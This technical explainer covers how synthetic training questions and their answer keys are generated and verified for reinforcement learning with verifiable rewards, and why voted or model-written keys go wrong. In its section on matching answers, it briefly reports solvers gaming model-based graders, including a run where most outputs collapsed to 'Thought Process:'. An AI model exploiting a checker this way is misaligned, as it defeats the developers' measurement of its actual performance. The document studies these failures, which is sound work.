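# Checking the Answer Keys of Generated Training Questions Against Retrieved Evidence

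## Why a generated question needs an answer key that can be checked

A language model first learns from large amounts of text and then trains further on tasks, many of them questions with a stored answer. The model attempts a question, a program compares the attempt with the stored answer, and training makes attempts that matched more likely. Developers have relied heavily on human writers for these questions, but human writers are slow and expensive. Developers now often have a language model write the questions instead, and Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Study Reconsidered* that such synthetic question–answer data plays a growing part in teaching language models.

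The question writer (also called the proposer or challenger in papers) is the model that writes a question, the solver is the model that attempts it, and the answer key is the stored reference answer. The question writer and solver are often copies of the same model. A question that is dull or too easy wastes some computing time, but a wrong answer key can do more damage because training rewards whatever matches the key.

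### From key to reward

The usual form of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score answers. RLVR replaces this model with a fixed verification function. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), the function typically checks for an exact match with the stored answer in mathematics, and for code it runs unit tests, which compare the code's output on set inputs with the expected output. In the simplest case, the function returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

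"Verifiable" here means only that the function can check whether an attempt agrees with the answer key, not whether the key is right.

How much the solver learns from a 1 or a 0 depends on its other attempts at the same question. Most RLVR systems, according to the 2025 survey, use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO draws a group of attempts at one question, 64 of them in the original experiments, and gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

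advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt gets the same advantage, so the whole chain of reasoning becomes more or less likely depending on its final answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the group's standard deviation biases training, and uses only the difference between the reward and the group average, which is easier to follow by hand.

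Consider an invented question, "In which year did the Alderby library designed by Ruth Hale open?", whose true answer is 1931. A solver makes eight attempts, of which three give 1931, one gives 1913, and four give other years. With the right key, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and each of the three correct attempts gets 1 − 0.375 = +0.625. If someone swaps two digits and the key reads 1913, only one attempt matches, the average falls to 0.125, and the mistaken attempt gets +0.875. The three correct attempts each get −0.125, the same as the four that gave other years.

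| Attempts | Right key (1931) | Wrong key (1913) | Right key, with division | Wrong key, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that answer 1931 | +0.625 | −0.125 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| One that answers 1913 | −0.375 | +0.875 | −0.77 | +2.65 |
| Four that give other years | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

When rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, the single mistaken attempt gets about twice the push that each correct attempt would have had under the right key. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the result. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes the same effect when the wrong key comes from a weak majority among the solver's own answers. The few attempts that match that key then have an outsized influence on the update.

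A wrong key does less harm when no attempt matches it, because all eight rewards are 0, each equals the average, and the solver learns nothing from the question. A wrong answer is rewarded only if at least one attempt makes the same error as the key, which is fairly likely when the solver started out as a copy of the question writer.

### What a program can settle

In mathematics and programming, the answer key can often come from something other than a language model. A calculator can compute 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7, and an interpreter can determine what a program prints for a given input. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model write coding tasks and then solve them, and it uses code because such tasks can be constructed and verified reliably. Running the code also reveals tasks that have no stable answer. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) accepts a generated coding task only if its program runs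 and gives the same output twice, which a program that draws random numbers would usually fail to do. Without this check, training on coding tasks collapsed under every reward design in the experiment.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference between fields as a "generator-verifier gap", meaning how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. The gap is wide in programming, since running tests on a function takes far less skill than writing it. It is narrow in arithmetic, because a model without a calculator can only check a sum by doing it again. Even a wide gap doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. In the paper's coding experiments, the model that writes each problem also writes five tests with expected outputs, and those outputs are themselves an answer key that can be wrong.

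The year a library opened can't be calculated, but an answer key of 1931 can be checked quickly against a page that records the date. Without that page, checking means recalling the date again from the same memory that may have produced the error. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) calls the quality of self-generated data a significant challenge wherever no outside checker exists. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025), which presents a method that draws its answer keys from documents hidden from the solver, says that the problem of verification had confined earlier work to narrow fields such as mathematics and code.

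### Keys from a majority vote

A system without documents or a calculator needs another source for its answer keys. Chen and colleagues see no reason to trust the question writer's answer over the solver's. Both usually start from the same pretrained model, and in these experiments they share weights, so both are equally prone to error. For arithmetic and algebra, Chen and colleagues use a majority vote. The solver answers each question four times, the most frequent answer becomes the key, and the answers that match it earn a reward of 1.

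A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A control run that rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format reached 82.6% and 55.3%. The voted keys therefore account for most of the gain on multiplication but less than a third of the gain on linear equations.

One sample that Chen and colleagues print shows how a wrong key could arise. The generated question was to calculate 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver worked out the division as about 3.69, kept only the integer part and answered 235, but the correct value is about 235.69. If most of the four answers drop the fraction in the same way, 235 becomes the key, and an attempt that keeps the fraction gets no reward.

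R-Zero applies the vote over several rounds of training, and its developers tracked how the keys changed. The system starts with two copies of one model, a question writer and a solver, and covers only mathematics. The solver answers each new question ten times. If *p* is the share of answers that match the most frequent one, the question writer's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, less a penalty for repetitive questions, so the reward is highest when half the answers agree. From a pool of 8,000 candidates, the system keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the vote, so a key can enter training even when seven answers disagree with it. The lower limit removes questions with scattered answers, which are often ambiguous or ill-posed. The upper limit removes easy questions, which also discards the keys on which the solver agreed most.

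After each of the first three rounds, Huang and colleagues compared the keys for 200 questions with answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose answers they assumed were correct. Key accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. The questions were also getting harder. The solver from the first round scored 59% on first-round questions and 47% on third-round ones. In samples of 200, chance can move each figure by six or seven points either way, so the fall is hard to doubt, but the exact levels are less certain because GPT-4o also makes mistakes. In an appendix, with Google's Gemini as the judge, key accuracy for the same 4-billion-parameter model falls from 71% after the first round to 48.8% after the third and 42.2% after the fourth. When a single model both wrote and answered the questions, key accuracy was down to 32.6% by the third round. Huang and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence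 in a model that answers its own questions. The solver's mathematics scores also dropped in the fourth round, though they doubt that wrong keys were the main cause.

### Why agreement is not correctness

A majority vote selects the answer a model gives most often, which may be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a voted key into two parts. The first is sampling error, where the model favours one answer but the sampled attempts happen to favour another. More attempts reduce this error. The second arises when the answer the model favours is wrong, and more attempts then make a wrong key more likely. If there are two possible answers and a solver's probability of being right is γ below one half, a vote among *m* attempts picks the wrong answer with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*m*γ²),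 which approaches 1 as *m* grows. A solver that is right 40% of the time gives a wrong key in 60% of cases with a single attempt, in about 75% with a vote among 11, and in about 98% with a vote among 101.

Wang and colleagues point out that a decisive wrong majority can appear highly reliable and that, in general, it cannot be identified without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with question difficulty. This fits the decline in R-Zero, where the question writer is rewarded for questions that divide the solver's answers. *Tool Verification* also describes how training reinforces the error. Once a popular wrong answer has become the key, training makes that answer more frequent, so its majority in the next vote is larger. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026),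 a survey, concludes that consensus gives "no independent guarantee of correctness".

Having the model check its own keys does not solve the problem. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training three small models to solve mathematics problems did not consistently improve their ability to judge solutions. The 3-billion-parameter model's score for judging fell from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training the same model directly on judging raised the score to 65.7%, but the labels for that training came from comparing answers with reference answers, so the method already requires correct keys.

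Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), two of whom also worked on R-Zero, make a serious counterargument in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the contributions of many questions, so a wrong key matters only so far as its error pushes the model in the same direction as the errors in other keys. In mathematics, they found that the errors in voted keys are mostly specific to one question and largely cancel, although training on true keys still gave better results. They expect the errors not to cancel where many questions share the same one, as with widely held misconceptions. That exception looks likely to be important for factual questions, because a wrong date in a popular reference work can spread to hundreds of pages and then to the models trained on them.

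### Four conditions for a sound question

Documents retrieved from outside the model provide a basis for checking the key that does not depend on the solver's habits. However, using them can introduce other errors, and a key that matches a document can still be bad. A sound factual question meets four conditions. Its key is supported, meaning that the documents collected for the question (the evidence) state or imply it. The question is answerable, meaning that the evidence is enough to work out an answer. The key is unique, meaning that no other answer satisfies the question as worded. Finally, the key is true in the world, regardless of what the documents say.

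The library question shows that a key can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose the evidence consists of two pages. One names Ruth Hale as the designer of the Marsh Street Library in Alderby, and the other gives 1931 as the year the Marsh Street Library opened. If the building opened in 1931 and Hale designed no other library in the town, the key "1931" meets all four conditions.

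Suppose the second page misprints the year as 1913, but the question writer entered the correct year, 1931, from memory. The key is true and no other year fits. The pages are enough to work out an answer, but that answer is 1913. They therefore don't support the key, and a solver that reads them correctly gets no reward.

If the first page is missing instead, the question can no longer be answered from the evidence. The remaining page still gives 1931 for the Marsh Street Library, and 1931 is still the only correct answer, but nothing on the page connects Ruth Hale with the building. A solver given only this page could match the key only by guessing or by already knowing who designed the library.

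If both pages are available again, but Hale also designed a second library in Alderby that opened in 1938, the question has two correct answers. The pages still support 1931 and lead to it, but the grader marks 1938 wrong even though it is also correct.

A key can also fail only the truth condition, though in more unusual circumstances. Suppose the second page comes from a town guide that went to press early, and a fire destroyed the building before it opened. The pages support 1931 and are enough to arrive at it, and no other year satisfies the question, because the building never opened. The solver is then rewarded for repeating a falsehood. An ordinary misprint that ends up in the key, such as 1913 in the worked example, breaks two conditions at once, because the true year then satisfies the question and the key does not.

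Someone who has only the two pages can judge whether they support the key and whether the question is answerable, but the second library and the fire don't appear on either page.

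## Building the question and its key from sources

The order in which a question writer works protects the answer key against some errors and leaves it open to others. For the Alderby library, the question writer can read a page about the building, notice the year 1931 and write a question with that answer. It can instead start with an answer, such as "Ruth Hale", and search for pages from which to build a question. Or it can start with a graph, a database of linked facts such as "Marsh Street Library – architect – Ruth Hale", and write a formal query whose result becomes the key.

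### Starting from a document

SPICE, which Liu and colleagues developed at Meta, draws its questions from 20,000 documents, half of them on mathematics and half on general subjects. The same model writes the questions and answers them. As question writer, it receives a passage of up to 5,992 tokens and writes either a multiple-choice question with four options or a free-form question, depending on which suits the passage. Free-form answers have a set type, such as an integer, a mathematical expression or a short string. The key comes from the passage. As solver, the model receives the question without the passage and answers it eight times. A rule-based program compares each answer with the key, accepting equivalent forms in mathematics and requiring an exact match elsewhere. The solver is rewarded for each match, and the question writer's reward is highest when half the attempts match.

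The passage is hidden from the solver, so the question writer has knowledge that the solver lacks, even though they share weights. Liu and colleagues argue that without this difference, a model that writes its own questions drifts towards simple and repetitive ones, and its factual errors compound as it trains on them. They compared SPICE with R-Zero, which generates questions from the model's memory and sets the keys by majority vote. The scores below are average percentages over 11 benchmarks, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning.

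| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | Gain over starting model | Lead over R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 44.9 | +9.1 | +5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 48.7 | +5.7 | +2.4 |
| OctoThinker-3B-Hybrid-Base | 14.7 | 20.3 | 25.2 | +10.5 | +4.9 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base | 20.5 | 29.9 | 32.4 | +11.9 | +2.5 |

The lead over R-Zero can't be attributed entirely to the documents, because the two systems also reward the question writer differently. In another comparison, a fixed model with 32 billion parameters wrote questions from documents while only the solver trained. This setup beat R-Zero with the two smaller starting models but did slightly worse than R-Zero with the two larger ones, so basing questions on documents is not enough by itself to produce better training.

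A cleaner test removes the documents from SPICE and changes nothing else. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score was 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. The starting model scored 35.8%, so about three-fifths of the improvement needed no documents. The other 3.2 points could come from more accurate keys, a wider range of subjects, or both. The range of subjects certainly matters. Training on the mathematical documents alone gave averages of 53.4% in mathematics and 29.8% in general reasoning, while training on the general documents alone gave 44.4% and 37.0%. How much the keys contributed is unknown, because Liu and colleagues do not report key accuracy for their system, as R-Zero's developers do for theirs.

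No step in SPICE separately checks the answer key. A question counts as valid if it has the right format and a program can parse it. The instructions are stricter. They tell the model writing the question to quote the sentences it relied on, solve its own question, confirm that only one answer fits, and return nothing if the passage yields no answer. But the model has to catch any errors it makes itself, and a question can pass even if the quotations are not in the passage. A simple text search would catch an invented quotation, but it couldn't tell whether a genuine one supports the key.

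Two questions that the system drew from the same passage on the solar system show how a key can become less directly supported by its passage. At step 50 of training, the question asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage gives as 3,475 km. At step 480, the question described an alien moon of the same diameter that orbits 374,000 km from its planet and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, and asked for the distance to the star. The key is 149,600,000 km, the passage's figure for the distance from the Earth to the Sun, but the numbers in the question give 374,000 × 1,391,000 ÷ 3,475, or about 149,708,000 km. The question writer seems to have started from the Earth–Sun distance, worked back to an orbit of 373,731 km and rounded it. The discrepancy is harmless in a multiple-choice question, because the other three options are far off. In a free-form question with an integer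 key, an exact match would reject every correctly calculated answer.

Liu and colleagues tell the question writer to avoid facts stated in a single sentence, because they make easy questions. But keys based on those facts are also the easiest to check. The harder the question, the more reasoning the model has to supply to get from the passage to the key, and the passage supports the key only if that reasoning is sound.

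*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from documents, but its solver reads them, along with distractor documents that the question writer may not have seen. This changes the effect of a false document. If a town guide gives an opening year for a library that never opened, a SPICE solver learns a falsehood about the world, whereas a SPELL solver mainly learns to find what its documents state. A SPICE question also has to contain all the context it needs, because the solver can't see the documents to look up what the question writer left out.

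### Starting from an answer

In the answer-first order, the key is chosen before the question is written. Search Self-play, for example, gives the question writer an answer and has it search for material to build a question around. The answers can be limited to short names and dates, which are easy to grade, and taken from a list that no language model wrote. The key is then certain to be a real name or date, but whether it answers the question depends on the question the writer produces.

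Suppose the answer is "Ruth Hale". A search finds a page stating that she designed a library that opened in 1931, and the question writer asks, "Which architect designed a library that opened in 1931?" The page supports the key, but many other architects also fit the description. The search started from the answer and found facts about it, but the solver has to work from the facts to the answer, and a fact about Hale may also be true of other people. A document-first question about the year the library opened has less of this problem, because a building normally has only one opening year. Making the clues vaguer to raise the difficulty lets even more answers fit.

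Shared names cause another kind of error. A search for the architect Ruth Hale may also return pages about a journalist with the same name. If the question writer combines the architect's library with the journalist's birthplace, each clue has a source, but no one fits both. A solver could still earn the reward by following one clue and ignoring the other. To catch this error, a checker has to confirm that all the pages are about the same person, since finding the name on each page isn't enough.

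Starting from an answer can also leave the question writer having to produce a question when the search finds little, and it may fill the gaps from memory. A document-first system can move on to another passage, and SPICE allows up to 1,024 attempts at each one. A system that starts from an answer similarly needs to be able to drop that answer.

### Starting from a graph of facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, is one of the largest. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) describes SynthKGQA, a method for generating questions from a knowledge graph, and uses it to build GTSQA, a set of 32,099 questions on Wikidata.

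First, a program selects a connected piece of the graph, typically 20 to 100 facts, by starting from a random entity and adding neighbours. A language model, GPT-4.1, uses this piece to write a question, its answer, lists of the entities the question mentions and the facts needed to answer it, and a query in SPARQL, a formal language for searching graphs. A program then runs the query on the whole graph and discards the candidate if the results don't include the model's answer, or if any listed fact or entity is missing from the facts that the query matches. Finally, a different model rewrites the question in more natural language. Only about 10–25% of candidates reach the finished dataset. Some are discarded because their facts are out of date, so the discard rate doesn't measure the model's error rate, but it suggests how many flawed questions a system without such a check might let through.

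One item asks who directed the Italian film, originally in French, based on Alexandre Dumas's novel *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*. The query matches any film with those three properties and returns its director. GPT-4.1 had proposed Fernando Cerchio, but the query on Wikidata returned both Cerchio and Henri Decoin, who directed another film that fits. A document-first writer with a page about Cerchio's film would have had no reason to suspect a second answer. Cattaneo and colleagues store both names with the item. They report that 73.9% of the training questions and 85.9% of the test questions have a single answer in Wikidata.

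The list of answers is complete only for the graph the query ran on. GPT-4.1 worked from pieces of an older, smaller graph, which a research group extracted from a 2015 copy of Wikidata. On that graph, the same query returns only Cerchio. Both films were already decades old by 2015, so the results differ because the newer graph records more facts, not because the facts changed.

A formal query can also test whether a clue is necessary. One question asks which instrument both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish play, and the key is the guitar. The query returns guitar, piano and voice when it includes only the clue about Geffen's child, but it returns just guitar when it includes only the clue about Lickerish, so the clue about Geffen's child is unnecessary. Cattaneo and colleagues ran this test on the whole dataset and found that about a quarter of the training questions contain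 a clue that the solver can ignore, though they allowed no such questions in the test set.

No program checks that the question's wording matches the query, which is tested only against the graph. The same model writes both and can misstate in English what it wrote correctly in SPARQL, and rewriting the question adds another chance for error. One original question asks for a Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer baseball film that Clarence Brown produced, but the rewritten version asks for one he directed. The key is probably still correct, but only because Brown happened to both produce and direct *Angels in the Outfield* (1951). In another item, a singer "born in" the Thai town of Suphan Buri becomes a singer "from" there, which could include people who only grew up in the town.

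For the test set, Cattaneo and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, each rewritten question with its supporting facts and required it to answer correctly twice in a row. Of 1,630 candidates, 47 failed only in the rewritten form, and 8 failed in both the rewritten and original wording. Human annotators compared the wording of 150 sampled test questions with their queries and found at least a near match in 92%. The 30,477 training questions did not go through the GPT-4o-mini test, so the wording is least certain in the questions used to train a solver.

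A document-first key can be wrong because the model misread the page or reasoned badly, whereas a graph-first key is the correct result of its query, but the question may not match that query. The graph-first method also limits questions to facts that the graph contains as triples. The reasons for a decision, or the order of events in a long report, rarely fit that form.

### Choosing a form for the key

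A program will compare the key with many attempts, so the key needs to leave little room for interpretation. Liu and colleagues limit string answers to three words and have the question state the unit for a number and the precision for a decimal. In SimpleQA and BrowseComp, two sets of factual questions that people wrote, each question was meant to have a single, short answer that would not change over time.

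Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, because the program only compares letters, but their options give information away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, a benchmark from human examinations with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. On a version whose questions and options a language model had written from documents, it was right 61% of the time. Model-written wrong options evidently tend to look wrong, and a solver can learn to spot them.

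Multiple choice also makes a wrong key more harmful. A wrong free-form key often matches none of the solver's attempts, so the solver learns nothing from it. With four options, a solver that guesses at random matches any given key a quarter of the time, and the chance that at least one of eight attempts matches is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. A wrong multiple-choice key will therefore usually cause a wrong answer to be rewarded. Even so, a mixture of the two formats did best in SPICE, averaging 44.9%, against 43.7% for free-form questions alone and 42.0% for multiple choice alone. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the reliable grading of multiple choice and the more flexible reasoning that free-form questions require.

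Numbers need a unit and a tolerance. *Loong* (Huang, Rishabh and colleagues, 2026), whose keys come from running code, converts units before comparing answers to physics problems, so that 1 km matches 1,000 m. It then accepts a relative difference of 1% by default and adjusts this tolerance when the reference answer has fewer digits. A tolerance like this would accept the answer of 149,708,000 km in the eclipse question, but it would not work for dates. One per cent of 1931 is more than 19 years, so the checker would accept any year from 1912 to 1950, including the misprint 1913. Each key therefore needs a stored type that determines which rule the program applies, and a year should match exactly. The question should also fix the precision. "In which year" makes 1931 a complete answer, whereas "when" leaves the grader to decide whether the year alone is enough if the key is 12 May 1931.

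Names need a list of aliases, meaning other names for the same thing. A solver that answers "the library on Marsh Street" has identified the right building, but an exact comparison with "Marsh Street Library" fails. Even in SynthKGQA, where the graph identifies each entity by a code, two of the eight test questions that failed in both wordings did so because of misspellings or exact matching. The record should keep aliases separate from additional answers. Henri Decoin and Fernando Cerchio, for example, are different people. If both names went into one list of accepted answers, the grader would treat solvers fairly, but nobody reading the list could tell that the question has two answers and may need rewriting.

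### Deciding whether two answers match

Some correct answers will differ from the key, however careful the format. A rule-based checker handles the differences that its programmers anticipated, but it can fail to recognise that 3 hours and 180 minutes are the same length of time. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on mathematics answers from a strong solver. Over 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but they rejected an average of 14% of the correct answers. They rejected 22% on the hardest of the four question sets, and above 40% in general science. Rejections of correct answers were more common for stronger solvers, which answer the complex questions where equivalent forms are hardest to recognise.

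A language model can recognise many more equivalent answers. Chandak and colleagues gave models the key and an attempt and asked only whether the two matched. On mathematics questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based standard, scoring 0.97 on Scott's π, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. A model with 671 billion parameters scored 0.98 with the key but only 0.72 without it. On science and general-knowledge questions, recent models given the key agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Comparing two answers is much easier than judging one from scratch, so the key is very useful to a grader, but an error in the key can also cause errors in grading.

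These results were obtained under two conditions that matter for generated questions. Chandak and colleagues first removed every question without a unique, specific answer, which cut the datasets by more than half, and they did not test solvers under pressure to fool the grader. Training creates that pressure because it reinforces any answer the checker accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that model-based checkers tend to accept too many answers. In one comparison on 500 mathematics problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no incorrect answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some model judges approve a response that consists only of a colon. In one training run using a judge with a similar weakness, 94% of the solver's outputs became the words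 "Thought Process:".

Many systems combine the two methods. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues apply the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a model. A solver trained this way averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. They then replaced the general-purpose model with one trained specifically to compare answers. The new checker was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but during training the solver found patterns that the checker wrongly accepted, and the average was only 55.6%. A checker's accuracy on a fixed set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

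SPELL similarly rewards an attempt if either of two checks accepts it. The rule-based check looks for the key anywhere in the response. In the other, the model itself compares the response with the key eight times and takes a majority vote. When Yang and colleagues removed the model's check, the average score fell from 47.2% to 44.0%, and the score on questions about financial reports fell from 45.8% to 39.4%. Replacing the vote with a single comparison lowered the average only to 46.6%. The rule-based check tolerates extra words, but it would also accept "Either 1913 or 1931" because that contains the right year. A program can prevent this by requiring one final answer in a marked place and comparing only that.

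Gupta and Joshi conclude that random grading errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that a solver can learn to trigger may stop progress or cause training to collapse. For short factual keys, this favours using strict rules with a good list of aliases and passing only the attempts they reject to a model. The rejected answers are also worth reading. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers collected a model's apparently wrong answers to use as deliberately false keys, but 16.4% were correct and had been marked wrong because the reference answers were incomplete or the comparison had failed.

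### What to store with each question

A question and its key are enough for training, but checking the key requires a fuller record. For each item in SynthKGQA, Cattaneo and colleagues store the original and rewritten questions, the model's proposed answer, the supporting facts, the query, and every answer the query returns on each of the two graphs. They checked the dataset against a copy of Wikidata dated 20 July 2025, and anyone can rerun the queries on a later copy to update the answers. In Loong, Huang and colleagues record each seed example's source, licence, contributor and creation date, along with the code that produces the answer.

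A question that comes from web pages needs a similar record, with passages in place of triples. For the library question, it might look like this:

| Stored item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Original question and every later version | Finding where the meaning changed |
| Key | 1931, type "year" | Choosing the right comparison rule |
| Aliases | None for a year; "R. Hale" if the key were the architect | Accepting other names for the same answer |
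| Address | Location of each of the two pages | Identifying the publisher and finding newer versions |
| Passage | The sentence naming Hale as designer and the sentence giving the year | Checking support without reading whole pages |
| Retrieval date | 4 March 2026 | Establishing which state of the page the question writer saw |
| Snapshot | A stored copy of both pages | Repeating the check after the pages change or disappear |
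| Reasoning | Hale designed the Marsh Street Library, which opened in 1931 | Locating the step at which a wrong key went wrong |

The address alone is a weak record because the page can change. If someone later corrects 1913 to 1931, a checker who follows the address will find a page that contradicts the stored key and won't know whether the question writer misread it. The retrieval date narrows down the explanation, and the snapshot confirms it by showing the text the writer used. Without the stored passage, however, the checker has to guess which sentence in the snapshot supports the key.

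A page can contain the answer without supporting it, so it is better to store the supporting passage itself. One GTSQA question is about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The supporting facts link Gregory to his son, the son to the grandson, and the grandson to "saint". But Gregory was also a saint, so the shortest route in the graph from his name to the answer is a single fact about the wrong person. Such routes are common. When a question needs a chain of four facts, only 13% of the facts on the shortest routes between its named entities and its answer belong to the real support.

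The difference affects training as well as checking. Cattaneo and colleagues trained three systems to retrieve facts from the graph, once with the shortest routes as the target and once with the true supporting facts. With the true facts, the share of test questions that a language model then answered correctly was 3.1 to 6.4 percentage points higher. A stored passage also has a more immediate use, since anyone who has the two sentences about the library can give them to another model with the question and see whether it answers 1931.

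## Testing whether the collected evidence leads to the key

If a model is given a question with the stored evidence and its answer matches the key, it may have followed the evidence, but it may also have guessed, remembered the answer or made the same mistake as the question writer.

### Round-trip consistency

The test is older than search agents. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, applied it to single passages using three versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, each trained on human-written questions. The first model picks a short piece of the passage as the answer. The second reads the passage and the answer and writes a question. The third reads the passage and the question, but not the answer, and picks its own answer. A program keeps the question if the two answers match. From a passage about Boston's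 part in the first modern World Series, the first model picked "1903", the second wrote "when did the red sox first go to the world series", and the third answered "1903", so the program kept the question.

Alberti and colleagues generated about 8 million questions in each of two styles and kept those that passed the test, 2.4 million of one style and 3.2 million of the other. They then checked small samples by hand. Of 46 questions that had passed, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of 44 that had failed. Since 30–40% of the questions passed, an estimated quarter of all the generated questions were correct. The test raised that share to 39%, so most of the questions that passed were still wrong.

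One published question-answer pair gives 2012 as the year *Rick and Morty* came out, although the series first aired in December 2013. Such an error could go undetected. If 2012 is the only year in the passage, a second model looking for a year will pick it too.

Errors at this rate were tolerable in 2019 because the generated questions were used only for a first stage of training, before human-written questions. Models trained on the filtered questions did better than models trained on unfiltered ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the key determines what the solver learns, so the same error rate would do more harm.

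Later systems kept the test but used different models. In *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020), GPT-2 writes the questions and BERT checks them. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 writes each question and later answers it again from the same passage. Using one model for both jobs weakens the test, just as majority voting weakens a key. Answering again catches a one-off mistake, but if GPT-4 tends to misread a passage, it will probably misread it both times.

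### From one passage to a search engine

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to questions whose evidence comes from a search engine. One model both writes and solves the questions, and each round of training has six steps.

1. A program draws an answer from a fixed set of 50,000. About a quarter of them are people and an eighth are dates or times.
2. The question writer receives the answer and the number of searches that the question should require. It works backwards, looking for a fact that leads to the answer, then for a fact that leads to that one, and so on. The search engine covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns three passages for each query.
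3. A program applies simple rules. It rejects empty or very short questions, questions that contain the answer, and questions that the writer produced without searching.
4. A verifier receives the question and everything that the writer's searches returned, mixed with four unrelated documents from searches for other questions. It cannot search. It reasons in no more than 50 words and gives one answer, and the question passes if a judging model finds that this answer matches the key. This step is RAG verification, after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has supplied.
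5. The solver receives only the question and makes five attempts to answer it, with up to ten rounds of searching in each.
6. Both roles learn from the results. The solver's update uses GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The question writer's update uses REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes a question and the searches behind it more likely in proportion to a reward, which here is the share of the solver's attempts that failed.

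Too few questions pass to fill every training batch, so the system fills the gaps with questions it accepted earlier and clears this stock every ten steps. In tests on another starting model, reusing questions gave better results than generating new ones until the batch was full. However, a wrong key can affect training several times if its question is reused.

Without step 4, the question writer could earn the full reward by writing questions that had nothing to do with their keys. Lu and colleagues state the aim of the whole game as a constrained objective:

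min over *u*, max over *v* of E[*r*(A(ρ), *a*\*)], subject to E[*r*(A(σ), *a*\*)] = 1

Here *u* and *v* are the policies, or ways of acting, of the question writer and the solver, and *a*\* is the answer from the fixed set. The symbol ρ is one of the solver's attempts with the search engine, and σ is the verifier's response to the question and the collected documents. A(·) extracts the final answer from a response, *r* is 1 if that answer matches *a*\* and 0 otherwise, and E averages over answers, questions and attempts. The question writer tries to minimize the solver's success rate while the solver tries to raise it. Questions count only if the verifier always answers them correctly from the writer's own search results.

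The verifier answers each question only once, so the program enforces a looser condition than "always". A question it would get right half the time has a 50% chance of passing. Requiring two correct answers in a row, as Cattaneo and colleagues did for their test set, would cut that chance to 25%. But a sound question that the verifier answers correctly 90% of the time would then pass only 81% of the time.

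The judging model also makes the test less strict, because it is instructed to accept numbers that are "equal or very close". This suits measurements but could let through a year that is off by one.

### One question from start to finish

Given the answer "Castle Drogo" and a target of three searches, the question writer recalled the architect, Sir Edwin Lutyens, and searched for him together with the castle. The results describe a country house in Devon that he designed, built between 1911 and 1930. The writer then searched for Lutyens and the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll and found that the two had laid out the Edwardian garden at Hestercombe House. A third search found an orangery there, also by Lutyens. The finished question asks for the 20th-century castle in Devon by the architect who created the garden at Hestercombe House with Jekyll, and mentions that the house is known for its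 listed orangery.

This question passes the rules because it is long enough, leaves out the castle's name and comes from real searches. A verifier can find Lutyens in the passages on Hestercombe and the castle in the passages on Castle Drogo. Four documents on other subjects are unlikely to mention another castle in Devon. In the attempt Lu and colleagues print, the solver searched for Jekyll's collaborator at Hestercombe, then for a 20th-century castle in Devon by Lutyens, and answered "Castle Drogo". The evidence supports every link, so the key is sound.

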